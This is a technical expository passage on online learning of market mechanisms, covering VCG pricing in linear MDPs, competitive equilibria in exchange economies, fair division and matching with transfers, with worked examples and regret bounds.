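Qiu and colleagues assume a linear MDP with d known features. The seller reserves the first K = T^(2/3) rounds for exploration, or 10,000 rounds out of a million, and charges nothing in them. Before each of these rounds, it does the following:

1. It computes the elliptical bonus of LSVI-UCB, written u_h(s, a), from the states and allocations it has seen.
2. It treats u_h/H as the reward and plans optimistically for it, with the same kind of regression and bonus as LSVI-UCB.
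3. It runs the resulting policy for one round and records the states, the allocations and the reported rewards.

The seller still explores optimistically, but to gain information rather than to increase welfare. A path to an unfamiliar state has a high artificial reward even if nobody benefits from that state.

One data set is enough because a policy's total bonus limits the error in its estimated value, whichever of the reward functions the seller applies. The seller therefore needs to make the largest total bonus that any policy could collect small. By the elliptical potential lemma, this maximum is at most of order βH²√(d/K) after K rounds. Here β, the factor that scales the bonus, is of order ndH, up to logarithms, because the total reward can be n times as large as for a single agent. The error is then of order

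n√(d³H⁶/K).

This bound covers everything the seller needs to compute: the welfare-maximising policy, the n values V*(R₋ᵢ), and the n values V^{π*}(R₋ᵢ). It applies even to policies the seller has never run from start to finish, because the regression combines data about their steps from different occasions.

In tabular MDPs, reward-free exploration needs more data than exploration for a known reward, by a factor of S. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, prove that linear MDPs don't require this extra data. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best for any reward function after about d²H⁵/ε² rounds. For a single agent, the error bound above corresponds to d³H⁶/ε² rounds, which is 100 times as many when d = H = 10. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, prove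 that at least order d²H³/ε² rounds are necessary and give an algorithm that matches this bound to within a factor of H, up to logarithms. Using one of these algorithms in the mechanism should reduce its regret, but the seller would have to check that it also estimates values accurately, since prices depend on values as well as policies.

The linear-MDP assumption is essential here. If only the optimal Q-function is linear in the features, reward-free exploration can take exponentially many rounds, even when transitions are deterministic.

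### Who bears the error in the price

After exploration, the seller plans optimistically for the reported total reward and runs the resulting policy π̂. The seller then estimates agent i's price as F − G, where F estimates V*(R₋ᵢ) and G estimates V^{π̂}(R₋ᵢ). The seller can make either estimate optimistic by adding the bonus at each step, or pessimistic by subtracting it.

For Ana, the correct values are F = 7 and G = 2. Suppose each optimistic estimate is 0.5 too high and each pessimistic one 0.5 too low. With an optimistic F and a pessimistic G, she pays 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, which is what using the machine is worth to her, so her expected utility is 0. With a pessimistic F and an optimistic G, she pays 6.5 − 2.5 = 4, and her expected utility is 2. Under the correct price, it would be 1. Welfare is 8 in both cases because the choice of estimates doesn't affect which policy the seller runs.

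The seller could also make both estimates optimistic or both pessimistic. In this example the errors would cancel and Ana would pay exactly 5. In general, though, the errors differ in size, and the seller would not know whether the price was too high or too low.

As with VCG-Learn, the seller can either use only the data from the exploration phase or continue to add data from later rounds. If it stops adding data, choosing policies optimistically serves no purpose, because the results of running an overestimated policy don't correct the estimate. The regret bound still holds because the exploration phase has already made the error small for every policy. A seller who planned with its plain estimates would have a bound of the same order. If the seller does add data, later rounds correct overestimates, and the part of the welfare regret that comes from choosing imperfect policies grows like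 √T instead of T^(2/3).

The table gives the upper bounds for honest agents, up to logarithmic factors. Seller-favouring prices use the optimistic F and the pessimistic G.

| Regret | Prices | Exploration data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Either | (nH + d^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) | nH·T^(2/3) + d^(3/2)H³·√T |
| Each agent | Agent-favouring | (nH + d^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) | nH·T^(2/3) + d^(3/2)H³·√T |
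| Each agent | Seller-favouring | (nH + d^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) | (nH + d^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) |
| Seller | Agent-favouring | (nH + nd^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) | (nH + nd^(3/2)H³)·T^(2/3) |
| Seller | Seller-favouring | nH·T^(2/3) | nH·T^(2/3) |

The theorems in the 2022 version of the work print the power of d as 2/3, but the proofs give 3/2, which matches the error bound n√(d³H⁶/K). The terms that contain d also seem to lack a factor of n, because the bonus is proportional to n and the proofs drop this factor when they add up the bonuses.

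When prices favour the seller, its regret comes only from the exploration rounds, because any later pricing errors are overcharges. The seller's regret also includes the errors in all n prices if they favour the agents instead.

Honest agents can still lose money, but their average loss per round goes to zero. Each agent's utility equals V^{π̂}(R) − V*(R₋ᵢ) up to the errors in F and G, where R contains her true rewards and the others' reported ones. This is close to V*(R) − V*(R₋ᵢ), which is non-negative. The mechanism is also asymptotically truthful. As long as the other agents' reports follow fixed reward functions, lying can't raise an agent's utility above V*(R) − V*(R₋ᵢ) by more than the estimation error, and honesty gives her almost that much. Qiu and colleagues put the total gain from lying at order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, when the seller uses only the exploration data.

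### How much data the guarantee needs

The lower bound for this problem is on the VCG regret, the same measure as for VCG-Learn. For at least three agents, at least four features and enough rounds, every algorithm has expected regret on some problem of at least order

n^(4/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3) + n²d√(HT),

even if all agents are honest. The first term extends the two-problem argument of Kandasamy and colleagues to H steps: a seller who always chooses well can't tell which of two prices is right. The second term comes from the cost of learning a good policy in a linear MDP, since the VCG regret is at least n times the welfare regret.

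The upper bounds therefore have the best possible dependence on T, but a large gap remains in n, d and H. The first term of the lower bound overtakes the second only after about n⁴d⁶/H rounds, ignoring constants, which is a billion rounds with ten agents, ten features and ten steps. In a run of a million rounds with those values, learning how the market works may add more regret than the special difficulty of learning VCG prices.

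The upper bounds are uninformative for runs that short. In the same example, with the missing factor of n included, the error bound falls below the largest possible welfare only when the exploration phase has more than d³H⁴ rounds, or 10 million. Since K = T^(2/3), the whole run must have about 30 billion rounds. Longer exploration would give a better guarantee. With K = dH^(4/3)·T^(2/3), the welfare losses during and after exploration are both of order ndH^(7/3)·T^(2/3), and the guarantee becomes informative after about 10 million rounds in total, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

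### Prices from a fixed data set

A seller may have years of records from an existing market and no chance to experiment. It should then choose its policy pessimistically. Let L(π) be a lower confidence bound on the value of policy π, and b(π) the margin of error in its estimate. If the seller picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound, then with high probability

V^{π̂} ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ V* − 2b(π*).

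Under pessimism, the loss is at most twice the margin for the best policy, so the seller only needs records that cover that policy well. Under optimism, the loss is at most twice the margin for the chosen policy. With a fixed data set that margin never shrinks, and an optimistic seller may choose a policy because the records contain little information about it.

Learning VCG prices requires more data than learning the best policy. Suppose Ana used the machine on the first day in every recorded episode. The records show that this policy is worth 8 and that Ben gets 2 on average, so the seller can match the best policy. But they don't show what the machine would have been worth to Ben on the first day, or whether his job would have broken it, so no method can work out Ana's price from them. The seller also needs episodes in which Ben used the machine on the first day, but it doesn't need any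 in which the machine stood idle. In general, the records should cover the best policy for all agents together and the best policy without each agent in turn.

*Pessimism Meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang, Kolar and colleagues, 2022) uses pessimism to learn the Markov VCG mechanism from a data set collected in advance. The learned mechanism is approximately efficient, truthful and individually rational, and the data don't have to cover every policy.

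The choice between favouring the seller and favouring the agents matters more in this setting than with reward-free exploration. A pessimistic estimate of V*(R₋ᵢ) is accurate if the data cover the best policy without agent i. An optimistic estimate can still be far too high, because a policy that the data don't cover might be excellent. Seller-favouring prices use the optimistic estimate, so they need much broader data than agent-favouring prices.

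### Revenue and other goals

A seller who wants to maximise welfare doesn't have to search for a mechanism, because VCG works whatever the rewards are. For other goals, the best mechanism may be hard to find. Lyu's dissertation, *Optimal Mechanism Design for Sequential Decision Making Processes* (2024), covers three problems of learning mechanisms in MDPs, which differ partly in how hard the optimal mechanism is to design.

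*A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design*, by Ai, Lyu and colleagues, studies how a seller can maximize revenue when its decisions affect how much bidders value later items. The seller holds a second-price auction at every step and sets reserve prices, the lowest prices at which it will sell. The paper's algorithm, CLUB, extends LSVI-UCB. Over K episodes of H steps, its revenue regret is of order H^(5/2)·√K, up to logarithms, if the seller knows the distribution of the random part of the bidders' valuations, and of order H³√K if it doesn't.

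CLUB achieves a √K regret rate without a phase of pure exploration, while the rate for learning VCG prices is T^(2/3). The seller has to estimate different things in the two tasks. In CLUB's setting it maximises expected revenue, so if it overestimates the revenue from a reserve price, it will set that price and see the revenue it actually earns. It doesn't need to estimate how the market would have developed without one of the bidders, as it would to calculate VCG prices.

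Bidders could still bid low in the hope of lower reserve prices later. CLUB rarely changes its policy and leaves a buffer period before new bids can influence it, so an impatient bidder has little reason to accept a loss now for a gain much later. Ai and colleagues don't assume that bidders are truthful, but this defence depends on bidders being impatient, which the VCG results don't require.

Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, use computer search to find mechanisms for goals other than welfare. An affine maximiser weights each agent's value, adds an extra score to some outcomes, chooses the outcome with the highest total, and sets VCG-style payments. It remains truthful for any weights and scores that don't depend on the agents' reports. Curry and colleagues extend this class to MDPs. An outer search adjusts the weights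 and scores, and an inner one solves the resulting MDP, for instance by reinforcement learning.

### A market that never restarts

In all these models, each episode restarts from a starting state, but most markets continue without resetting. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) replaces the total reward per episode with the long-run average reward per round. An agent's price per round is the average welfare the others would get under the best policy without her, minus the average they get with her.

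Without restarts, the seller can't evaluate a new policy immediately, because for a while the state still reflects the old one. A lying bidder can also do more lasting damage by steering the market into a bad state, which the seller may need many rounds to notice and get out of.

The algorithm in Leon and Etesami's paper runs in blocks of increasing length, which they call episodes although the market doesn't restart between them. The seller keeps the same policy throughout a block. Each block starts with a short mixing phase, when the seller charges nothing while the market settles into its long-run pattern under the new policy. A much longer phase with fixed prices follows.

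Between blocks, the seller solves n + 1 linear programs, one to find its policy and one for each agent with that agent left out. Each program solves for the long-run frequency of every combination of state, action and next state. Linear programming works because average reward is linear in these frequencies. As in UCRL2, the seller also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities from a confidence set. In the main version, prices favour the seller.

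To collect data on the policies that leave out each agent in turn, the seller uses only randomised policies that visit every state-action pair with frequency at least δ. This replaces the reward-free exploration phase. The restriction lowers the average payoff by at most ε, and for any ε the seller can compute a δ small enough to guarantee this.

Leon and Etesami also assume that, whatever the seller does, the market can move from any state to any other in a single round with probability at least α. The distance to the long-run pattern is then multiplied by at most 1 − αS each round. This very strong assumption excludes, for example, a warehouse that can't go from full to empty in one day. With 100 states, α can be at most 0.01, since the probabilities of the next states add up to 1.

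With 10 states, 4 actions, α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a failure parameter of 0.05, the paper's formulas give the hundredth block a mixing phase of about 9 rounds and a priced phase of about 226,000. The first 100 blocks take about 15 million rounds, of which only about 730 are free, so the free phases have little effect. But prices change slowly. In the first block, every bidder pays 1 per round, the most that an allocation could be worth to her, for about 53,000 rounds. A real bidder would probably leave, although these payments don't matter in the limit.

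In the version of June 2025, the theorem gives a welfare regret of order

εnT + n·α^(−4/3)·δ^(−1/3)·S^(−1/2)·T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The regrets of the seller and of the bidders together have n² in place of n. For a fixed ε, the average welfare loss per round falls to order nε, not to zero. Honest bidders don't lose money on average in the long run, and a bidder can't gain on average by lying if the others draw their reports from fixed distributions for each state and allocation.

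Leon and Etesami add that a seller who knows T can choose ε of order T^(−1/3) and get regret of order T^(2/3). This calculation treats δ as a constant. But taking inferior actions with frequency δ usually adds regret proportional to δ, so δ has to shrink along with ε, which makes the second term grow. If both are of order T^(−1/4), the two terms balance and the bound is of order T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. A sharper analysis might still reach the lower rate, because the proof relies on only one visit to each state-action pair per block and the long priced phases should produce many more.

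Ordinary reinforcement learning without restarts needs much weaker assumptions. UCRL2 requires only that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite average time. One-step reachability implies uniform mixing, and Powell, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call even uniform mixing restrictive in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Average Reward MDPs Without Mixing*. For linear MDPs, *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* obtains regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with an efficient algorithm and no strong assumptions about the dynamics.

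These results can't simply replace the reachability assumption in a VCG mechanism, because they bound only the regret of the policies that the learner runs. Reachability ensures that the seller keeps returning to every state, including those that matter only for the policies that leave out one of the agents. In a market where some states are hard to reach, the seller would have to visit them deliberately, and without restarts it would also have to return from them.

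## Learning a competitive equilibrium in an exchange economy

VCG mechanisms require agents to pay money, which is awkward when the agents are teams in one company that share a computing cluster. The teams could instead trade resources, for example by swapping spare memory for another team's processors. *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Bandit Feedback* (Guo, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2022) studies a planner, such as the cluster's manager, who works out the allocation that such trading would lead to. The planner doesn't know how much each team values the resources and has to learn this from noisy feedback. Upper confidence bounds are poorly suited to this problem, so Guo and colleagues use random sampling instead.

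### Endowments, prices and equilibrium

An exchange economy has n agents and m divisible goods, with one unit of each good in total. Agent i starts with an endowment e_i, which lists how much of each good she owns. At prices p, her budget is the value of her endowment, and her demand is the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. In a competitive equilibrium, every agent gets her demand, and total demand for each good is at most the one unit available. Only relative prices matter, because doubling all prices also doubles all budgets.

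Suppose Ana owns all the memory and Ben owns all the processors, one unit of each. Ana always spends half her budget on each good, while Ben spends a quarter of his on memory and the rest on processors. Let memory cost 1 per unit and processors cost q. Ana's budget is then 1 and Ben's is q, so together they want 0.5 + 0.25q units of memory. At q = 2, this equals the one unit available, so processors cost twice as much as memory in equilibrium. Ana gets 0.5 units of memory and 0.25 units of processors, and Ben gets the rest.

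Agents who spend fixed shares of their budgets have Cobb–Douglas utilities. Ana's utility from x units of memory and y units of processors is x^(1/2)·y^(1/2), and Ben's is x^(1/4)·y^(3/4). In equilibrium, Ana's utility is 0.35 and Ben's is 0.68. Without trade, both would have zero utility because each needs both goods.

No agent is worse off in equilibrium than with her endowment, because she can always afford to keep it. The equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no agent can gain unless another loses. If another allocation helped one agent and hurt nobody, her new bundle would cost more than her budget, and every other agent's bundle would cost at least as much as that agent's budget. The bundles would then cost more in total than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible.

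### Two measures of loss

In each of T rounds, the planner chooses bundles and prices, and every agent reports a noisy utility for her bundle. Guo and colleagues measure the planner's mistakes in two ways. One is the equilibrium loss, which adds up, over all agents, the gap between the highest utility each agent could have afforded at that round's prices and the utility of her bundle.

The fair-division loss ignores prices, since in this application the planner uses them only to compute the bundles. It is the larger of two amounts:

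- the total by which agents fall short of the utility of their endowments;
- the total by which they fall short of their utilities in a Pareto-efficient allocation, using the efficient allocation that makes this total smallest.

The planner could easily reduce either amount alone to zero, one by leaving each agent with her endowment and the other by giving everything to one agent.

An allocation can have no fair-division loss and still be far from an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues show this with an example of three agents. The bundles here differ slightly from theirs because the allocation they print isn't quite efficient. Agents 1 and 2 each own 0.45 of the memory and 0.05 of the processors, but mainly want processors. Agent 3 owns the remaining 0.1 of the memory and 0.9 of the processors, and mainly wants memory. In equilibrium the two prices are equal and agent 3 gets all the memory.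 Suppose the planner instead splits the memory equally between agents 2 and 3, and the processors between agents 1 and 2. This allocation is efficient and leaves everyone better off than with her endowment, so it has no fair-division loss. But agent 3 contributed most of the processors and could have bought all the memory at equal prices. Her shortfall at those prices is 0.5, and no other prices reduce the equilibrium loss to zero.

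So a small fair-division loss doesn't guarantee a small equilibrium loss. In the other direction, the endowment part of the fair-division loss can't exceed the equilibrium loss, because an agent can always afford her endowment. The efficiency part compares her with an allocation that doesn't depend on the planner's prices, and Guo and colleagues analyse it separately. They say neither loss can be bounded straightforwardly in terms of the other.

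### Why upper confidence bounds fail

In equilibrium each agent maximises her utility within her budget, so optimism looks like a natural choice. Guo and colleagues considered two ways to apply it.

One way to apply optimism is to add a bonus to each agent's estimated utility function, as LSVI-UCB does with Q-values. But an equilibrium may then not exist, because the bonus is larger for unfamiliar bundles and can make a lopsided bundle look better than a balanced one. As an extreme case, suppose three agents each own a third of a unit of each of two goods, and with the bonus, each agent's estimated utility depends only on the good she has more of. At equal prices, each wants 2/3 of a unit of one good and none of the other. At least two of them must want the same good, and together they want 4/3 units of it when only one unit exists. If one good is cheaper, all three want only that one, so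 no prices balance supply and demand.

The other way is to raise each parameter of the utility function to its upper confidence bound. An equilibrium then exists, but the inflated parameters may never converge to the true ones, and the loss can grow in proportion to T.

The example of Ana and Ben illustrates this. It isn't from Guo and colleagues, whose class of utilities doesn't quite include Cobb–Douglas. Suppose the planner knows Ana's shares but, given the data, Ben's share for memory could be as high as one half. If the planner assumes it is one half, the agents seem to want 0.5 + 0.5q units of memory, and the prices become equal.

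| | Correct share (0.25) | Overestimate (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of processors, if memory costs 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana's bundle | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Ben's bundle | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Ana's true utility | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Ben's true utility | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Ben's shares add up to 1, so overestimating his share for memory means underestimating his share for processors. The planner predicts a utility of 0.50 for each agent, which is more than Ana gets in the true equilibrium but less than Ben gets. The overestimate therefore doesn't give an upper bound, and the first inequality in the proof for UCB1, that the estimate is at least as high as the true optimum, has no counterpart here.

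Ben's feedback doesn't correct the mistake either. A bundle with 0.5 of each good is worth 0.5 to him whatever his shares are, as the planner predicted. The planner therefore learns nothing about his shares and chooses the same bundles again. At equal prices Ben would rather have (0.25, 0.75), which is worth 0.57 to him, so the equilibrium loss is about 0.07 in every round, or about 70,000 over a million rounds.

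### Sampling utilities at random

Guo and colleagues assume that agent i's utility for a bundle x is μ(θ_iᵀφ(x)). The planner knows the increasing function μ and the features φ, which transform the amount of each resource separately, but not the m positive weights in θ_i. This form covers linear utilities and the widely used CES (constant elasticity of substitution) utilities, (Σ_j θ_ij·x_j^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ determines how easily one resource can replace another.

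The planner begins with an initial phase in which every agent gets each resource by itself several times. In every later round, it does the following:

1. For each agent, it fits an estimate θ̄_i to her past feedback.
2. It draws weights at random from a normal distribution centred on θ̄_i. The covariance is α²Q_i⁻¹, where Q_i is the sum of φφᵀ over her past bundles and α sets the overall spread.
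3. If the drawn weights aren't allowed, for example because one is negative, it replaces them with the nearest allowed ones.
4. It computes the equilibrium as if the drawn weights were correct, and hands out the resulting bundles.

The second step resembles Thompson sampling, but the distribution doesn't come from updating a prior. Its spread is largest in directions where the planner has little data, so the planner keeps trying different values there. In the example, if the planner draws 0.3 as Ben's share for memory, processors cost about 1.67 and he gets (0.5, 0.7). This bundle is worth 0.64 to him if his true share is 0.25, but only 0.59 if it is 0.5, so his feedback now helps the planner tell the two shares apart.

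Both losses are at most of order

n·(m + m²/√M)·√T,

up to logarithms, where M is the number of times the planner repeats the initial trials. Setting M = m² gives nm√T. Each repetition takes as many rounds as there are agents or resources, whichever is larger. With 5 agents and 3 resources, this makes an initial phase of only 45 rounds, but with 100 agents and 20 resources it takes 40,000. In each of those rounds at least 80 agents get nothing. A shorter phase is possible, at the cost of a weaker bound.

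### How the proof uses optimism

Optimism still has a role in the proof, but for one agent at a time. At the prices of a given round, let x* be the bundle that is truly best for an agent within her budget and x_t the bundle she gets. Write u for her true utility and ũ for the sampled one. If the draw happens to overestimate x*, then

u(x*) ≤ ũ(x*) ≤ ũ(x_t) ≤ u(x_t) + estimation error.

This is the chain of inequalities for UCB1. The second step holds because x_t has the highest sampled utility of any bundle the agent can afford. Guo and colleagues show that a draw overestimates the utility of any given bundle with probability at least about 0.075, or once in 13 rounds. Occasional optimism is enough for the √T rate, but it multiplies the bound by about 66. Even without the other constants and logarithms, the bound with 3 resources improves on the trivial one only after about 40,000 rounds.

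Two steps in the proof seem to need repair. The probability of 0.075 applies to a bundle chosen before the draw, but x* depends on the draw through the prices. If the planner draws a high memory share for Ben, memory becomes more expensive, and his best affordable bundle shifts towards processors. This matters less when there are many agents, because a single draw then hardly moves the prices. The proof for the fair-division loss also assumes that each agent can afford her true equilibrium bundle at the planner's current prices. But at equal prices, Ben's true bundle of (0.5, 0.75) costs 1.25, which exceeds his budget of 1. The √T rate may well be correct, but it is less certain than the regret bounds for bandits.

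If it is correct, equilibria are easier to learn than VCG prices, whose regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). The equilibrium loss is a more lenient measure because it evaluates each bundle at the prices the planner set and doesn't penalise wrong prices in themselves. When the planner overestimates Ben's share, Ben loses 0.18 and Ana gains 0.15 compared with the true equilibrium. The equilibrium loss includes only the 0.07 that Ben could have gained by buying a different bundle at the wrong prices.

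### What the simulations measure

Guo and colleagues simulated 5 agents with CES utilities and 3 resources over 2,000 rounds, for ρ = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The equilibrium loss grew more slowly than the number of rounds in all three cases. Results were similar for 8 agents who shared two types of machine and had utilities based on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much parallel machines speed up a job.

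These results probably understate the loss. To find the best bundle an agent could afford, the simulation drew at most 50 affordable bundles at random and took the best of them. The true best bundle is usually better than that, so the simulation can miss small losses. The simulation also didn't compare the algorithm with any others. It didn't test the fair-division loss, because with 5 agents and 3 resources this requires searching a 15-dimensional space of allocations.

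### Optimism with fixed budgets

Optimism works again if budgets don't depend on prices. In a Fisher market, each agent has a fixed amount of money to spend instead of an endowment of goods. When utilities are linear, the equilibrium maximises Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, each raised to the power of that agent's share of the total money. Nash welfare rises with every agent's value for every good. Upper confidence bounds on these values therefore give an upper bound on the highest possible Nash welfare, which is the first step in the argument for UCB1.

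The equilibrium between Ana and Ben also maximises a weighted product of their utilities, but the weights are their budgets, which depend on the prices. Ben's budget is twice Ana's at the correct prices, but equal to hers when the planner overestimates his share for memory. The estimate therefore changes the objective as well as the predicted utilities, so there is no fixed maximum to overestimate.

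*Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback* (Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues, 2023) uses optimism for Fisher markets in which one item arrives per round and the planner must give it to an agent. The planner divides the upper bound on each agent's value for the item by her average utility per round so far. If all budgets are equal, the agent with the highest ratio gets the item. Suppose Ana's upper bound is 0.6 and her average utility is 0.4, while Ben's upper bound is 0.4 and his average utility is 0.2. Their ratios are 1.5 and 2, so Ben gets the item.

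A version of this algorithm that restarts from time to time has regret of order √T in Nash welfare, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Yamada and colleagues prove a regret bound of only order T^(2/3) for their explore-then-commit algorithm. Using plain averages instead of optimistic estimates can fail for the same reason as greedy choice in a bandit. In simulations with random values, joke ratings, and the prices people would pay for household goods, the optimistic algorithm without restarts did worse than plain averages at first but better in the long run. Ordinary UCB, which maximises total utility, did worse than giving items away at random, because some agents got very little.

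The √T rate applies when fairness is required only in the long run. *Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) requires the planner to be fair in expectation while it is still learning, for example by ensuring that no player expects to prefer another's allocation. The lowest achievable regret in social welfare is then of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and explore-then-commit achieves this rate.

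Optimism also works when agents swap whole items without prices. *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2025) studies a market where each of N agents owns one house and the goal is an allocation that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. If the preferences are known, the top trading cycles algorithm finds this allocation. Every agent points to the owner of her favourite house, those who form a cycle swap houses and leave, and the rest repeat the process. In the centralised version, agents rank the houses by upper confidence bounds in every round, and the planner runs the algorithm on these rankings.

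If the result is wrong, some group would gain by trading. At least one member must have ranked the house she got above the better one she would get from the trade, or the algorithm would not have produced this result. She has therefore overestimated the house she now lives in, and living there corrects her estimate. Lin gives each agent's regret as order N·ln T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in value between neighbouring houses in any agent's ranking. The proof counts only an agent's own ranking errors, but she can also lose a house through another agent's error. Counting everyone's errors adds a factor of N, and the regret remains logarithmic in T.

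Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Welfare Maximization in Competitive Equilibrium*, also return to optimism, for exchange economies that change over time.

### Wider classes of preferences

Guo and colleagues' method requires knowing the form of the utility function in advance. *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Noisy Combinatorial Markets* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2021) avoids this requirement by estimating buyers' values for bundles of goods directly. If every estimate is within a small margin of the true value, the equilibria of the estimated market are approximate equilibria of the true one. Like reward-free exploration, this approach relies on accurate estimates everywhere instead of optimism. The number of bundles doubles with each additional good, so the paper's better algorithm stops sampling bundles that provably can't be part of an equilibrium. In experiments, it produced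 better estimates than the basic version from far fewer samples.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) fits a neural network to each student's preferences by asking which of two schedules she prefers, then uses the networks to compute the final allocation. This allows for complicated preferences, such as wanting courses that go well together, but the learning takes place before the allocation rather than through repeated use.

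Some economies may not be learnable without assumptions about the form of costs or preferences. *Online Learning for Equilibrium Pricing in Markets under Incomplete Information* (2023) studies an operator who must buy a fixed amount from suppliers with unknown costs. It gives an example in which, if the suppliers' costs need not be strongly convex, no algorithm can keep unmet demand, excess cost and excess payments all sublinear. Strong convexity means that the cost of each additional unit rises at some minimum rate as supply increases. Without it, a tiny change in price can cause a large jump in supply. For example, a supplier with a constant cost of 5 per unit offers nothing at a price of 4.99 and everything it has at 5.01.

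### Agents who misreport

The guarantees of Guo and colleagues also assume honest feedback, but an agent in an exchange economy can gain a lot by lying, even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose Ana claims to spend 90% of her budget on memory. The price of processors falls from 2 to 0.4, and she gets 0.9 units of memory instead of 0.5, with the same 0.25 units of processors. Her true utility rises by about a third, and Ben's falls from 0.68 to 0.45.

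If she claims to want only memory, processors become worthless, Ben can afford nothing, and she gets everything. This is a case of a general result in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016). The lie multiplies her utility by √(2/ε), where ε is Ben's share for memory. The factor is 2.8 for a share of one quarter and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. In Fisher markets, lying can at most double an agent's utility if utilities are linear, and raise it by at most 44% if they are Cobb–Douglas. Polak shows that the 44% limit also holds in Cobb–Douglas exchange economies with two goods if every agent owns some of both. With more goods, the factor can't exceed the number of goods.

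A cluster manager who measures performance automatically would be harder to deceive than one who relies on the teams' reports. A large market may also discourage misreporting. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) points out that market mechanisms are usually truthful for an agent who can't affect prices, so they may be approximately truthful when each agent is a small part of the market.

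The planner can learn from strategic users when there is a single resource. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) considers users who don't know how much computing power they need. Max-min fairness gives users with small demands all they need and divides the rest among the others in proportion to their entitlements. For example, if four users with equal entitlements need 0.1, 0.28, 0.4 and 0.5 of the resource, the first two get what they need and the others get 0.31 each.

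The planner learns the users' demands and uses high estimates, because a user whose demand it underestimates could lose out and would have a reason to exaggerate. As in Devanur and Kakade's auction, the upper bounds are there for protection, not to guide exploration. In the main parametric model, the capacity wasted over T rounds is of order nT^(2/3), up to logarithms, if users must never gain by lying, with high probability. It falls to n√T if users may gain by lying as long as the average gain vanishes. The method doesn't extend easily to several resources, because users can exchange resources only when there is more than one. Lin leaves the same problem open for housing markets, where top trading cycles is truthful for agents who know their preferences but may not be for agents who are still learning them.

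## Matching markets run by a learning planner

Ride-hailing companies and freelance platforms match the two sides of a market and set the payments between them. Upper confidence bounds work better for this task than for learning the equilibrium of an exchange economy, where a wrong price changes what the equilibrium maximises. In the standard model of matching with payments, agents have no budget limits and the equilibrium always maximises the total value of the matches. A planner who overestimates the value of every possible match therefore overestimates the maximum total value.

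### Stable matching with transfers

Suppose two clients, Ana and Ben, each need a freelancer, and Cara and Dan are available. The value of a pair is what the match is worth to the client plus what it is worth to the freelancer, before any payment. The freelancer's amount is usually negative because the work takes time.

| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A transfer is a payment within a matched pair. An agent's net utility is what the match is worth to her, plus the transfer if she receives it or minus the transfer if she pays it. An outcome is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched, and no client and freelancer could both gain by leaving their partners and agreeing on their own transfer. Because two agents can divide the value of their pair in any way, the second condition holds if, for every client and freelancer, their two net utilities add up to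 at least the value of matching them.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proved in 1971 that a stable matching always has the highest possible total value. Adding up the second condition over the pairs in the best matching shows that the agents' net utilities in a stable matching total at least the value of the best matching. Transfers cancel out, so these net utilities also add up to the value of the stable matching, which must therefore be as good as the best one. In the example, the best matching pairs Ana with Dan and Ben with Cara, for a total value of 1.1. The other matching includes the most valuable pair but totals only 0.9, so no transfers can make it stable.

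The planner can find the best matching with a linear program. Write w(i, j) for the value of client i and freelancer j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if they are matched and 0 if not. The program is to

maximise Σ x(i, j)·w(i, j), where each agent's x-values add up to at most 1 and none is negative.

It doesn't need to require whole numbers, because some optimal solution always consists of zeros and ones. Its dual program is to

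minimise Σ p(a), where p(i) + p(j) ≥ w(i, j) for every client i and freelancer j, and no p(a) is negative.

The constraints of the dual are the two stability conditions, with p(a) as the net utility of agent a. By linear-programming duality, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the best matching creates exactly enough value to give each agent a net utility of p(a). The transfer to an agent is p(a) minus what her match is worth to her. In the example, one solution gives net utilities of 0.4 to Ana, 0.15 to Ben, 0.45 to Cara and 0.1 to Dan. Other solutions exist because there is usually more than one stable way to divide the value.

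### Why upper estimates work

Now suppose the planner doesn't know the values and has the following upper estimates.

| Pair | True value | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cara | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ana and Dan | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The planner matches Ana with Cara and Ben with Dan because their estimated total of 1.5 is higher than the 1.4 for the other pairing. That estimate also exceeds 1.1, the true value of the best matching. The loss is therefore at most the planner's total overestimate for the two pairs it chose, which is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The actual loss is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The bound doesn't include errors in the estimates for Ana with Dan or Ben with Cara.

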